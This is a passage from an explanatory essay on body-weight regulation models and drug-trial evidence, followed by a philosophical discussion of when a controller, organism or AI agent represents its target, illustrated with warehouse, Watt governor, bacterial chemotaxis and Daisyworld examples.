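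The *dual intervention point model*, which Levitsky and Speakman both helped to develop, combines elements of the set point and settling point models. The body actively resists further loss below a lower threshold and further gain above an upper one. Between the two is a "zone of indifference", where physiology exerts little or no control and weight depends on food, habits and surroundings. In engineering, a range in which a controller does nothing is called a dead zone.

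The passive equation needs one extra term, a correction c:

dW/dt = (p − eW + c)/ρ

Here p is the daily intake that a person's surroundings encourage. Suppose that the thresholds are at 60 and 80 kg and that the body corrects intake by 0.5 MJ a day for each kilogram beyond them:

- below 60 kg, c = 0.5(60 − W)
- from 60 to 80 kg, c = 0
- above 80 kg, c = −0.5(W − 80)

With p at 12 MJ, the weight settles at 70 kg. If richer surroundings raise p to 13 MJ, it settles at about 76 kg, exactly as in the passive model, because the person is still inside the zone. At 15 MJ the passive model predicts 87.5 kg, but the upper threshold limits the weight to about 82 kg. Another person whose upper threshold is 110 kg would reach the full 87.5 kg in the same surroundings. When p falls to 9 MJ, the passive model predicts 52.5 kg, but hunger keeps the first person at about 58 kg. The compensation ratio is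 zero inside the zone and about 0.74 for further changes in p once the weight is outside it.

A warehouse agent could work the same way, ordering extra goods only when the stock falls below 80 units and cancelling deliveries only when it rises above 120. If a fifth of the stock leaves each day, any steady delivery rate between 16 and 24 units a day will keep the stock inside this range without the agent ever acting. A delivery rate of 20 units a day would make the stock settle at 100, even though neither of the agent's two reference levels is 100.

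The two thresholds could be called a set point with a wide tolerance, since most thermostats also tolerate a small error before they switch on. Some defenders of the set point do define it as a range. *Metabolic and appetitive regulation of adipocyte mass during treatment of obesity* describes it as a narrow range within which the body functions healthily. Speakman and colleagues point to two differences. Their model has no target in the middle of the zone, and each threshold can move without the other, so the zone can be wide in one person and narrow in another. The thresholds are still reference levels, though. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* (Müller, Geisler and colleagues, 2018) describes the model as two set points with a settling point between them.

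Speakman and Elmquist argue that the thresholds evolved under separate pressures. They link the lower one to the risk of running out of energy, especially during illness, when people lose their appetite, and to the demands of reproduction. The upper one protected our ancestors from predators, since fatter animals may escape more slowly and spend more time exposed while feeding. By about two million years ago, early humans had grown larger, lived in groups, and used weapons and fire. Many of the predators also died out. Mutations that raised the upper threshold then did little harm, so they accumulated at random, more in some families than in others. Speakman calls this the "drifty gene" hypothesis, in contrast to the older "thrifty gene" hypothesis, in which famines favoured people who stored more fat.

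If this is right, the mutations made little difference until food became abundant, and then some people gained a lot of weight while others stayed lean. That would explain why, after about fifty years of plentiful food, fewer than 40% of Americans have obesity. Some genetic evidence also supports drift. Among 112 variants linked to obesity, Wang and Speakman found signs of positive selection in only five, no more than in a random sample of other variants. This is a reasonable argument against thrifty genes but weaker support for the thresholds, because genes that acted directly on appetite could have drifted in the same way.

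Speakman also argues from mathematical models that evolution would produce tight control around one weight only if the risk of starving or of being caught by a predator changed unrealistically steeply with each extra kilogram. With more plausible numbers, the two risks roughly cancel over a wide range of fatness, so natural selection barely favours any one weight within it. In a rival model by Higginson and colleagues, the two thresholds move together instead of independently. Speakman and Elmquist attribute that result to the model's assumptions.

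Their account also removes the need to posit leptin resistance. If low leptin signals starvation but high leptin does not signal the upper threshold, then an obese person's weak response to extra leptin is normal. Some other signal must then act at the upper threshold, and nobody has found it. *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation* calls the way the body stays below that threshold "completely unknown". Some defence against weight gain does seem to exist, at least in animals. According to *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain*, overfed animals eat less than usual until they return to their original weight.

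Speakman and Elmquist cite holiday weight as a sign of the zone of indifference. Americans often gain 0.3 to 0.5 kg over the holidays and don't lose it afterwards, although a strong set point should remove it. But most of the gain should also disappear in a simple passive zone. With a time constant of 160 days, a person who went back to eating normally in January would lose nearly all of the gain by November. If the gain persists, either the person's habits have changed slightly or the body can remain stable at many compositions on the same diet, as in the second class of models that Chow and Hall describe.

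The most serious objection to the model comes from dieting. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues point out that people with obesity often struggle to lose even 5% of their weight. The model predicts that their bodies won't resist this loss, because they should be far above their lower threshold. Yet studies find that their energy expenditure adjusts, and some find that their hunger increases. The reviewers suggest that some of this hunger may come from knowing that one is on a diet. That may be true, but it doesn't explain the change in expenditure.

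The table gives the six models as Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues classify them, with "settling point" in their sense of weak compensation.

| Model | Predetermined weight? | Active correction | Why people become obese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set point | Yes | Strong when working properly | The body resists its own corrective signals |
| Dynamic equilibrium | No | None | Nothing opposes the surroundings |
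| Settling point | Yes | Weaker than with a set point | The correction is too weak |
| Hall–Guo | Yes | Weak against overfeeding | The set weight drifts up |
| Operating point | Yes | Strong | The set weight drifts up, the correction fails, or both |
| Dual intervention point | Two thresholds | Only beyond the thresholds | The upper threshold has drifted up |

The "yes" for the operating point model is debatable, since Bar and colleagues derive the resting level from two curves rather than assuming it. Only the dual intervention point model makes the strength of the correction depend on a person's starting weight. Researchers can test this difference but have not yet done so decisively. Speakman and Hall concluded in 2023 that experiments to decide between the models were "sorely required", and Pennington Biomedical (2026), the research centre where Ravussin works, was still calling for them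 in January 2026.

### The regulated quantity

All these models can be written for weight or for fat, and it isn't clear that the body regulates either. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues use "body weight" for convenience and say that the regulated quantity is unknown. Some researchers propose that the body senses weight through the load on the legs. Others propose that it regulates fat, lean tissue, the carbohydrate stored in muscle and liver, stress hormones, or the rate at which cells use energy.

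Fat is traditionally thought to be what the body regulates, but the evidence is mixed. When experimenters changed people's diets for 48 hours so that they stored or burned extra fat, their leptin didn't change, so leptin alone can't be tracking fat closely over short periods. Levitsky and colleagues add that several studies found that how much people chose to eat had little or no relation to their fat, but a strong positive relation to their lean mass. According to the "collateral fattening" hypothesis, the body drives eating to protect or rebuild lean tissue and gains fat as a side effect.

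The relation between lean tissue and eating can't show whether the body regulates lean tissue, because people with more muscle also burn more energy and may be eating to replace it. The evidence for stored carbohydrate is also mixed. Some studies found that people ate more after a day on which they had burned more carbohydrate than they had eaten, but others failed to reproduce the effect. The body may also regulate more than one quantity. *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation* proposes separate systems for the two oldest candidates, one that responds to gravity and one that responds to leptin.

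The choice of variable affects every measurement of compensation. If the body regulated lean tissue precisely but let fat vary with food and activity, an experimenter who overfed volunteers and measured their fat would find little compensation and might conclude that there was no set point. Measuring lean tissue in the same volunteers would seem to show a very precise set point.

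## What disturbing body weight has shown

Researchers have disturbed people's weight by starving them, overfeeding them, injecting them with leptin, and giving them drugs that suppress appetite or drain sugar into the urine. The drugs that drain sugar are the most informative, because patients don't notice the energy they are losing.

### Starvation, overfeeding and leptin

Between November 1944 and December 1945, Ancel Keys and his team at the University of Minnesota underfed 32 conscientious objectors to test ways of rehabilitating starved people. *Modeling transitions in body composition* describes 12 weeks on a control diet, 24 weeks on restricted food and 20 weeks of recovery. At the end of the control period, the men weighed about 69 kg on average and ate about 3,490 kcal a day. They then lost about 25% of their weight, according to *Fasting*, and once they could eat freely, they ate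 more than they had before the experiment.

The overeating is evidence against a purely passive model, but it doesn't distinguish a single set point from the two thresholds of the dual intervention point model. The average man's BMI fell from 21.7 to about 16, and Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues put the lower threshold near 20, so both models predict strong hunger.

The men's fat also overshot its original level. Only 12 of the 32 stayed until the end of free eating, but they were probably a fair sample, because *How dieting might make some fatter* finds that they had lost fat and lean tissue in much the same proportions as the rest. An integral controller of fat could cause this overshoot, as the warehouse controller did with its own target. So could the process that *Collateral fattening in body composition autoregulation* describes, in which the body gains fat as a side effect of rebuilding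 lean tissue.

Overfeeding pushes weight the other way. In a 1995 study, people overate for six weeks, then ate as they liked for another six and lost an average of 55% of the weight they had gained. A passive body with the 160-day time constant of the earlier example would have lost about 23%. The observed loss implies a time constant of about 53 days, so something besides the cost of maintaining a heavier body probably sped it up. Some of the gain was probably water and stored carbohydrate, which disappear quickly, and some volunteers may have deliberately eaten less, so the faster loss could have happened without a regulator of weight.

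The dual intervention point model predicts that people resist overfeeding only when they are near or above their upper threshold. Several studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that lean and heavy people gained similar amounts of weight from similar surpluses, but a study published in 1963 found that lean people gained less. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues speculate that because the 1963 study took place in 1950s Edinburgh, where people's surroundings encouraged overeating less, only its lean volunteers were close to their upper thresholds, whereas everyone in the later studies was. Without an independent measure of how strongly people's surroundings encourage them to eat, the model can fit either result.

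Many researchers think the body resists weight loss more strongly than weight gain. Endotext, an online endocrinology textbook, describes the body's defence against an energy surplus as poor and says the signals regulating energy balance matter more the longer a deficit lasts. But in a 1995 study, energy expenditure seemed to adjust more after a 10% weight gain than after a 10% loss, although the study did not formally compare the two.

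Leptin injections disturb the signal instead of the weight. If the brain compares leptin with a reference level, extra leptin should act like extra fat and make the person eat less and lose weight. In human trials, this mostly hasn't happened. Some volunteers lost no weight, and others lost a moderate and highly variable amount even when their leptin rose to 19 times the level in the placebo group. These results count against a simple lipostat that responds to high leptin as readily as to low leptin. They fit both leptin resistance and the dual intervention point model, in which leptin matters mainly at the lower threshold.

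### A hidden loss of energy

Volunteers know when they are being starved or overfed, which makes their eating hard to interpret. How much dieters eat depends on their appetite and on how hard they try to stick to the diet. If they eat more after six months, they may be hungrier or may have stopped trying.

Canagliflozin, a diabetes drug, avoids much of this difficulty. It blocks SGLT2, a protein the kidneys use to return glucose to the blood, so patients lose some glucose in their urine. According to *SGLT-2i*, patients taking drugs of this class lose about 300 to 360 kcal a day this way. Polidori and colleagues analysed a 52-week trial in which 153 patients took canagliflozin and 89 took a placebo.

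The patients did not know whether they were taking the drug, and the trial included no diet or exercise programme, according to *Weight Loss Leads to Strong Increase in Appetite*, from NIDDK, the US government's institute for diabetes research. Patients on the drug lost about eight pounds (3.6 kg) on average, and the loss slowed after about six months.

Nobody recorded what the patients ate for a year. Polidori and colleagues calculated it from the body's energy budget, which in simplified form is

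ρ dW/dt = I − E − G

Here I is the energy a person eats each day, E is the energy they burn and G is the energy they lose as glucose. The left side is the energy the body gains or loses as its weight W changes, where ρ is the energy in a kilogram of body weight. The researchers knew how each patient's weight had changed, and they could estimate G for the drug and E from a mathematical model of metabolism, so they could solve the equation for I.

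Suppose a patient loses 360 kcal of glucose a day and their weight has settled 3 kg below where it started. If each lost kilogram lowers expenditure by 25 kcal a day, the patient burns 75 kcal less. Because their weight is stable, the other 285 kcal must come from extra food. That is 95 kcal of extra food a day for each kilogram lost, close to the 100 that Polidori and colleagues found. Without extra eating, the patient would lose 14.4 kg before their weight settled.

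In the trial, too, the extra eating grew in proportion to the weight lost, as it would under proportional control. Like the warehouse's proportional controller, appetite offsets only part of a lasting disturbance. In the example, it offsets 79%. The patients' weight levelled off below its starting point, which is evidence against integral control, although a year may be too short to see the effect of a very slow integral controller.

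The result counts more strongly against the dynamic equilibrium model, in which weight loss has no effect on intake. It also fits poorly with the dual intervention point model. Most people with type 2 diabetes are overweight, so these patients should have been well above their lower thresholds, where the model predicts no compensation. The result could still fit the model if the drug makes people hungry in some other way, perhaps by lowering blood sugar. But the drug starts to lower blood sugar within days, so hunger from that source should appear early instead of growing with the weight loss.

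None of this requires a reference weight. Eating 95 kcal more for each kilogram lost is the same rule as eating a fixed amount minus 95 kcal for each kilogram of body weight, just as the warehouse agent's 0.8(100 − x) was the same as 80 − 0.8x.

Results with empagliflozin, another drug of this class, are similar. *Exploring the disconnect* reports that patients lost about 3 kg, although they were expected to lose about 11 kg based on the glucose they lost. By the end of the study they were eating about 270 kcal a day more than at the start. The paper also reports that mice on canagliflozin ate about 40% more and lost no weight, while mice given the same drug but a fixed amount of food became lighter. Fixing the food cuts the feedback path while the disturbance continues, a test that also distinguished the two warehouses.

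Leptin's role is less clear in the 2026 study *Weight loss by sodium-glucose co-transporter 2 inhibitor canagliflozin is followed by rebound*. The drug made *db/db* mice overeat, and by the thirteenth day they had gained more weight than untreated mice. These mice have defective leptin receptors, so their overeating can't have depended on normal leptin signals. They also have severe diabetes, so the drug may have affected their appetite for other reasons. Mice that had become fat on a rich diet kept off the weight they lost on the drug.

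### A trial that found no compensation

Rajeev, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence of compensatory changes in energy balance*, tested directly for extra eating. They gave people with type 2 diabetes 12 weeks of dapagliflozin, a similar drug, and 12 weeks of placebo, in random order, and analysed results from 49 of them. The main measure was how much pasta with tomato sauce they ate at a laboratory lunch, which averaged 433 g on the drug and 428 g on the placebo. The researchers also found no difference in hunger, speed of eating, energy expenditure or the brain's response to pictures of food.

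The 95% confidence interval around that 5 g difference is wide, running from 128 g less on the drug to 139 g more. The patients lost 2.8 kg on dapagliflozin and 0.9 kg on placebo, a difference of about 2 kg. At 100 kcal per kilogram, they should have been eating about 200 kcal a day more on the drug, or roughly a tenth of an ordinary day's food. A tenth of this lunch is a little over 40 g, well inside the interval. The trial is therefore compatible with both the increase that Polidori and colleagues calculated and no increase.

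Rajeev and colleagues acknowledge that the patients may have eaten differently outside the laboratory. Some patients might also have realized they were on the drug and deliberately eaten less, but the researchers think this unlikely because hunger ratings and brain responses didn't change either. Frequent urination, one of the most common side effects in the trial, still gave patients a possible clue that they were on the drug.

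Rajeev and colleagues calculated that 24 weeks on the drug should remove about 7 kg if nothing compensates, which works out at about 3.5 kg in 12 weeks, but their patients lost about 2 kg more than those on placebo. The researchers suggest that the patients' bodies may have saved energy instead of taking in more. They measured expenditure in 20-minute sessions under a ventilated hood, which would have missed any energy saved by moving around less.

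A second trial, SEESAW, gave patients empagliflozin for 24 weeks and found no consistent change in reported appetite or in the gut hormones that affect it. *Central Responses to SGLT2 Inhibition* warns against treating calculated intake as a measurement of appetite. The warning is fair, since people could eat an extra 200 kcal a day without feeling any hungrier. It casts less doubt on the extra eating itself, because if the patients didn't eat more, the missing energy needs another explanation.

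### Drugs that suppress appetite

Semaglutide and tirzepatide imitate gut hormones, including one called GLP-1, and reduce appetite. People on these drugs can go on losing weight for well over a year, whereas dieters usually stop within 6 to 12 months. Hall (2023), in *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau*, tried to explain the difference with a model in which the change in daily intake is

ΔI = −P − kΔW

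P is the treatment's constant effect on intake, in kcal a day, and k is the strength of the appetite feedback, in kcal a day per kilogram. Because ΔW is negative during weight loss, the second term raises intake. Hall took 95 as the normal value of k, from the canagliflozin trial, and then fitted P and k for each treatment to the average weights in published studies.

If expenditure falls by ε for each kilogram lost, weight levels off after a loss of P/(k + ε). Hall estimates ε at about 25 kcal a day per kilogram, which gives the approximate final losses in the last column.

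| Treatment | Push P (kcal a day) | Feedback k (kcal a day per kg) | Plateau after | P/(k + ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | 830 | 82 | 12 months | 8 kg |
| Semaglutide | 1,300 | 49 | 24 months | 18 kg |
| Tirzepatide | 1,560 | 48 | 24 months | 21 kg |
| Gastric bypass | 3,600 | 58 | 24 months | 43 kg |

The time to reach the plateau depends on the feedback, not the push. The time constant is ρ/(k + ε), so weaker feedback slows the approach. With ρ at 28 MJ (about 6,700 kcal) per kilogram, the time constant is about 63 days for the diet and 90 for semaglutide. Hall concludes that the drugs and the surgery work partly by weakening the feedback. With semaglutide's push but the normal feedback of 95, the final loss would be about 11 kg instead of 18.

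These values are rough. The preprint put the push from surgery at more than four times that of dieting, while the published version, *Physiology of the weight-loss plateau* (2024), puts it at more than three times. Both values come from fitting the weight curve, assuming that the push stays constant once the dose is constant. A dieter whose effort faded over the year would also reach a plateau early, and the fitted model would include some of that fading in its estimate of appetite feedback. The canagliflozin estimate is less prone to this error because patients make no effort to lose glucose.

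*Metabolic and appetitive regulation of adipocyte mass during treatment of obesity* interprets the drugs differently. It argues that they lower the set point for fat for as long as people take them. In Hall's model this is the same claim in other words, since the equation can also be written as

ΔI = −k(ΔW + P/k)

In this reading, the drug does not act on food intake directly. It lowers the reference weight by P/k, about 27 kg for semaglutide, and weak feedback brings the person's weight down by about 18 of those 27 kg. The two readings predict the same weight and food intake at every moment, so a trial that records only those cannot distinguish them.

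### Weight regain after the drugs stop

Two large trials randomly assigned people taking GLP-1-based drugs to continue or stop. In STEP 4, everyone took semaglutide for 20 weeks, then 268 people stopped and were followed for another 48 weeks. In SURMOUNT 4, everyone took tirzepatide for 36 weeks, then 335 people switched to a placebo for 52 weeks. Those who stopped regained weight rapidly, which *Weight Regain After GLP-1-Based Therapy Discontinuation* (2026) interprets as a return towards their pre-treatment set point.

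*Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management* (West, Scragg and colleagues, 2026) combined these trials with others, for a total of 37 studies and 9,341 participants. On average, people regained 0.4 kg a month after stopping any weight-loss drug, and 0.8 kg a month after stopping semaglutide or tirzepatide. At those rates, they would return to their starting weight after 1.7 and 1.5 years, respectively. The 1.5-year figure is a projection, because the data used for it end a year after people stopped the drugs.

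A passive system, like one with a set point, returns to its old level when the pressure that moved it stops, as the dieter's weight did in the earlier example after intake returned to 12 MJ a day. Regaining weight after treatment therefore doesn't show that a set point persisted through it.

The average speed of the regain isn't evidence of active correction, because a passive return would be at least as fast. People had lost 14.7 kg on the two newer drugs and regained about 9.9 kg in the first year. A passive body would regain about 13 kg in that time with the 160-day time constant, or about 11 kg with Hall's lower value for ε. With the normal appetite feedback of 95, nearly all of the lost weight would return within a year. The feedback could still be present, since people may work hard to keep the weight off and the drug takes time to leave the body.

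The speed of regain also depends on how people lost the weight. West and colleagues found that regain was about 0.3 kg a month faster after drugs than after diet and exercise programmes, even when people had lost the same amount. If regain depended only on the distance from a set point, the method shouldn't matter. They suggest that people keep the habits they learn in the programmes, whereas a drug's effect ends when they stop taking it. In Hall's terms, part of the push remains after a programme and almost none after a drug. The comparison is indirect, though, and the people in the two sets of trials may have differed.

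A mouse experiment provides better evidence that something outlasts the weight loss. In UT Southwestern's *Persistent hunger may be behind weight regain after loss* (2026), researchers fattened male mice on a high-fat diet for 20 weeks, then restricted their food until they reached a normal weight. Some could then eat freely. Others first spent 8 or 28 days eating only as much as normal mice. Even after 28 days, the formerly obese mice overate once they could eat freely. Those given immediate free access to ordinary food ended up heavier than mice that had never been obese.

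Both sets of mice now had the same food, so a passive model with unchanged parameters would predict the same weight for both. The formerly obese mice had kept some effect of their obesity, which the researchers interpret as a raised set point. It could also be a lasting change in how strongly the mice respond to food, or in the fat tissue itself, and either would raise the settling point without any stored target. Evidence that the mice returned to their own former weights, and did so again after a second diet, would favour a defended level but wouldn't identify what defended it.

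Energy expenditure provides less support for the idea that the body keeps defending its old weight. If the body did this by saving energy, the saving should last as long as the weight stayed down. The *International Society of Sports Nutrition position stand* on dieting, published in 2026, concludes that the fall in expenditure beyond what the weight loss itself explains is often modest, and much smaller or absent once weight is stable. This also weakens the objection that such falls in people with obesity count against the dual intervention point model.

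### Fasting people near and far from the threshold

Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues propose an experiment to distinguish the set point model from the dual intervention point model. Researchers would have healthy underweight people and people with obesity fast for a day or two, then let them eat freely. Under the set point model, both groups should compensate to a similar extent, because both have moved away from their set points. Under the dual intervention point model, the underweight people should compensate sooner or more strongly, because they are close to their lower threshold, while the people with obesity are far above theirs.

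Experiments that measure how much people eat after a fast should offer bland food. In a 2024 study, volunteers spent 24 hours either fasting or eating as much as they burned, and then had free access for a day to vending machines with 40 kinds of food. They ate no more after fasting than after eating normally. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues suspect that the food was so appealing that it hid the effect of hunger.

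A small version of the experiment is under way. Pennington Biomedical's *Experimental Approach to Test Predictions of Body Weight Regulation Models* describes a pilot with 12 people, half with a BMI below 20 and half with a BMI of 30 or more. Each will spend five days in a sealed room that measures energy expenditure, with one day of balanced eating, two of fasting and two of drinking as much of a flavoured liquid meal as they want. Volunteers qualify only if they rate their liking for the drink between 5 and 8 out of 9. The main result will be each person's total energy balance over the five days. Pennington Biomedical (2026) was still recruiting volunteers in May.

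With six people in each group, the pilot is mainly useful for planning a larger study, and even a clear difference between the groups could be interpreted in more than one way. Two days without food create a larger energy deficit in a heavier person, and matching the deficits would require fasts of different lengths. Lean people also lose proportionately more lean tissue. Losing half a kilogram of fat is a 5% loss for someone with 10 kg of fat, but just over 1% for someone with 40 kg. A set point controller that responded to percentage changes would therefore produce more hunger in the leaner person, which the dual intervention point model also predicts. After 22 hours without food, leptin fell by a larger percentage in lean people than in people with obesity. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues count this result in favour of the dual intervention point model, but it is ambiguous in the same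 way.

More fundamentally, nobody knows what the body regulates. Two days of fasting is a large disturbance if it regulates stored carbohydrate, but if it regulates fat, Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues think researchers would need to maintain a deficit for weeks. People also know when they are fasting. An SGLT2 drug could create a longer and better hidden deficit in both groups by causing energy loss through urine, which the reviewers list among the possible methods. But researchers would then be giving underweight people a drug that makes them lose weight.

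## When does a system represent its target?

Even a decisive feeding experiment would leave open what it means for a body, or an AI agent, to contain a target. The warehouse rules 0.8(100 − x) and 80 − 0.8x place identical orders, but only one of them has the number 100 written in it. To claim that one system represents its target and another doesn't, we need conditions that a system can fail. There are five worth separating:

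- Some internal state varies with the desired level.
- The system compares that state with the current level.
- Changing that state alone changes the level the system reaches.
- The state can be wrong about what design, training or evolution shaped the system to achieve.
- The same state guides behaviour in more than one situation.

### What each condition demands

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation". In the most permissive sense, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

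Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures this information as the drop in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from knowing another:

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z)

Here R is the internal state, z is the thing it may represent, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty about a value. Suppose managers set a warehouse's target to 80 or 120 with equal probability, and some activation in the agent's network always indicates which. The activation carries one bit of information about the target. If the target is always 100, there is no uncertainty to reduce, so the activation carries zero bits even if the network stores the number perfectly. An experimenter therefore can't find a constant target by looking for correlations, and has to vary the target or compare agents whose training favoured different levels.

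A correlation also doesn't show what the state does. An activation that encodes 100 might represent the target, the shelves' capacity or a forecast of next week's stock. Of these, the system compares only the target with the current stock to decide what to order. Theories of representation don't usually require this comparison, because most of them concern states that describe the world, such as perceptions and maps. Yetman's account covers only those. A target is a directive state, one that shapes what the system does. If a warehouse with a target of 100 holds 60 units, the target is unmet, but nothing in the system is false.

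Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, gives two requirements for a directive state to count as a representation. First, fine changes in the state must produce fine changes in the outcome. Parts of the cerebellum that keep a person upright contribute to throwing a ball, but fine changes in them don't produce fine changes in the throw, so they don't represent it. Second, the state must be able to produce the same outcome through different behaviours. Activity in a monkey's premotor cortex can make the monkey grasp an object with whichever fingers and arm path the object requires, so Ward counts it as a representation of grasping. A motor neuron in the spinal cord can make a muscle contract in only one way, and Ward calls it a mere trigger.

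A warehouse target that met Ward's requirements could hold the stock at 100 by ordering goods, cancelling deliveries or sending surplus back, depending on what the supplier allowed. But if ordering 8 units and ordering 9 count as different behaviours, almost any controller meets them. Ward discusses the same difficulty with a heart that can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and sketches two possible answers. Which differences count may depend on the purpose of the explanation or on the part of the system that uses the state, though neither answer gives an exact boundary.

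Philosophers also disagree about whether a representation must be capable of error. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual system carries as much information as before, so information alone cannot explain why the image is wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore both require that a representation can be wrong, as well as that it carries information and is used. A target has to be judged correct or incorrect by a standard outside the network. If training rewarded a stock of 100 and the network stored 97 as its target, the target would be wrong even if the agent held the stock at exactly 97.

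The table shows which conditions each view imposes. Yetman offers the conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary.

| View | Varies with the desired level | Enters a comparison | Changing it moves behaviour | Can be wrong | Works in several situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Information, use and misrepresentation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
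| Yetman, for descriptive states | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ward, for directive states | Not separately | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A represented target | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The bottom row gives the minimum requirement for a target in the control engineer's sense. The possibility of error matters to developers checking whether training produced the target they intended. Use in several situations matters to anyone who wants to rely on a target from one test in another.

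### The Watt governor

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine near a constant speed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing higher and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

In 1995 the philosopher Timothy van Gelder used Watt's governor to argue that a system can regulate something without representing anything. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor that repeatedly measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the valve, and moves it. Watt's governor has no such steps, and standard explanations of it never mention representations. Van Gelder added that the governor's arms lag behind the engine whenever its speed is changing, so their angle doesn't correlate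 properly with the speed. His deepest objection was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relation he thought too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another.

In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms does stand in for the engine's speed. The valve can't respond to the speed directly, so Watt added the arms to turn speed into something the linkage could use. Someone who didn't understand the governor would need to be told this first. Bechtel treats the lag as an ordinary delay that can make a representation temporarily inaccurate, and he sees no reason why a state can't stand in for something it also influences.

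Bechtel's reply is convincing, but it concerns only the engine's *current* speed, and a system can represent a current value without having a target, as a thermometer does. The computational governor compares the current speed with a desired speed, but Watt's governor has no part that corresponds to the desired speed. The weight of the balls, the length of the arms, the linkage and the valve together determine where the engine settles, and nothing computes the difference between two speeds. Under a heavier load the engine settles at a lower speed, because the valve stays further open only while the arms hang lower. The proportional warehouse controller misses its target in the same way.

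Changing the length of the governor's linkage would change the speed at which the engine settles, just as changing a lever changes the water level in the tank with floats. So the governor passes the test of changing one part and seeing whether the settling point moves, although it doesn't compare the engine's speed with a desired speed. It does worse on Ward's requirement of flexibility, because its arms can open the valve in only one way, by moving the linkage. This weakens the case for treating the angle of the arms as a directive representation of the valve opening, even though the arms control the valve.

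Later engineers built governors with an adjustable spring that pushes against the force from the whirling weights. The spring's tension varies with the desired speed, and an operator can make the engine run faster just by tightening the spring. The valve moves one way if the spring is stronger and the other way if the weights are, so the opposing forces compare the desired speed with the actual speed. This governor represents its target, although it is as continuous and mechanical as Watt's. Van Gelder was right that a system can regulate without a sequence of calculations, but it can also represent a target without one.

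### A bacterium that returns exactly to its resting level

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by chemotaxis, alternating straight runs with tumbles that point it in a random new direction. Receptors on its surface control an enzyme, and the more active the enzyme is, the more often the cell tumbles. When the cell swims into a higher concentration of an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate, the enzyme's activity falls and the cell keeps going. Activity then returns to its old level even if the concentration stays high, so the cell can detect a further rise.

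Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler explained the exactness of this return with a model in 1997. One enzyme attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors at a steady rate V, and the tags raise activity. Another removes them at a rate proportional to the activity a. In simplified form, the number of tags m changes at a rate of

dm/dt = V − ka

If V is 2 tags a second and k is 6 (both invented numbers), the number of tags stops changing when activity is one third of its maximum. If an attractant cuts activity to 0.1, removal slows to 0.6 tags a second, and the receptors gain 1.4 a second. The extra tags raise activity until it returns to one third, whatever the concentration of attractant.

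In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi, Yun Huang, Melvin Simon and John Doyle showed that this is integral control. The equation can be rewritten as dm/dt = k(V/k − a), where V/k is the reference level and the tags are the running total of past errors. But the cell doesn't have to store the value one third anywhere, because it is the ratio of two reaction rates.

The bacterium still meets some of the conditions. The two opposing reactions together act as a comparator, and the reference level can change. In 1999, Uri Alon and colleagues varied the amount of the tag-attaching enzyme. This changed the cells' resting rate of tumbling, but the cells still returned accurately to their new rate after a stimulus. However, the bacterium has no state that serves only to specify the reference level. The rate constant k, for example, affects both that level and the strength of each correction.

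It is also hard to see how the reference could be mistaken in any useful sense. Mutants without the tag-removing enzyme tumble almost constantly and are bad at finding food. The missing enzyme already explains this behavior, so saying that they have the wrong target adds nothing to the explanation.

### Daisyworld

James Lovelock and Andrew Watson published the Daisyworld model in 1983 to show how living things could stabilise a planet's temperature without foresight or planning. Black and white daisies grow on an imaginary planet under a slowly brightening sun. Black daisies absorb more sunlight and are warmer than their surroundings, while white daisies reflect more and are cooler. Both kinds grow fastest at 22.5 °C and stop growing below 5 °C or above 40 °C. Under a weak sun, black daisies spread because they are warmer, and this warms the planet. Under a strong sun, white daisies take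 over and cool it.

The model's usual parameters, with a simplified equation for local heat, make black patches 10 degrees warmer than white ones. The two kinds can coexist in balance only if they grow equally fast, which puts the black patches at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C, the same distance from the optimum. The planet's average temperature is then

T = 32.5 − 20A

where A is the share of sunlight that the planet reflects. As the sun becomes about 80% brighter, white daisies replace black ones and A rises from about 0.33 to 0.67. A bare planet would warm from about 5 to 51 °C. Daisyworld cools slightly, from about 26 to 19 °C, so it more than cancels the disturbance.

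No part of Daisyworld senses the planet's temperature or represents a target for it. The model's 22.5°C optimum is the local temperature at which each daisy grows best. Still, raising that optimum by 3 degrees under a sun of standard brightness would raise the planet's temperature by about 3.4 degrees. An investigator who changed the optimum in small steps and saw the planet's temperature change with it might mistake the optimum for the planet's set point.

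Daisyworld does not represent the daisies' optimum temperature as a target, because nothing in it compares the planet's temperature with that optimum. A daisy grows just as fast at 17.5 °C as at 27.5 °C, so its growth rate doesn't show whether it is too cold or too hot. The direction of the correction comes from competition between dark and white daisies. If dark daisies were cooler than white ones, the same optimum would no longer produce the same regulation. An AI researcher who edits a quantity inside a network and sees a change in the level at which its behaviour settles therefore also needs to trace how the quantity produces that change to tell whether it is a represented target.

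### What perfect regulation requires

The bacterium's exact return to its resting level might suggest that perfect regulation requires a stored target. The closest theorem to this idea is the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in the 1970s. It applies to linear systems with fixed parameters that face disturbances from a known family, such as constant loads or oscillations of one frequency. Suppose the controlled system is stable and its error dies away to zero for every disturbance in the family, even after small changes in its parameters. Then the controller must use feedback from the regulated quantity and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances.

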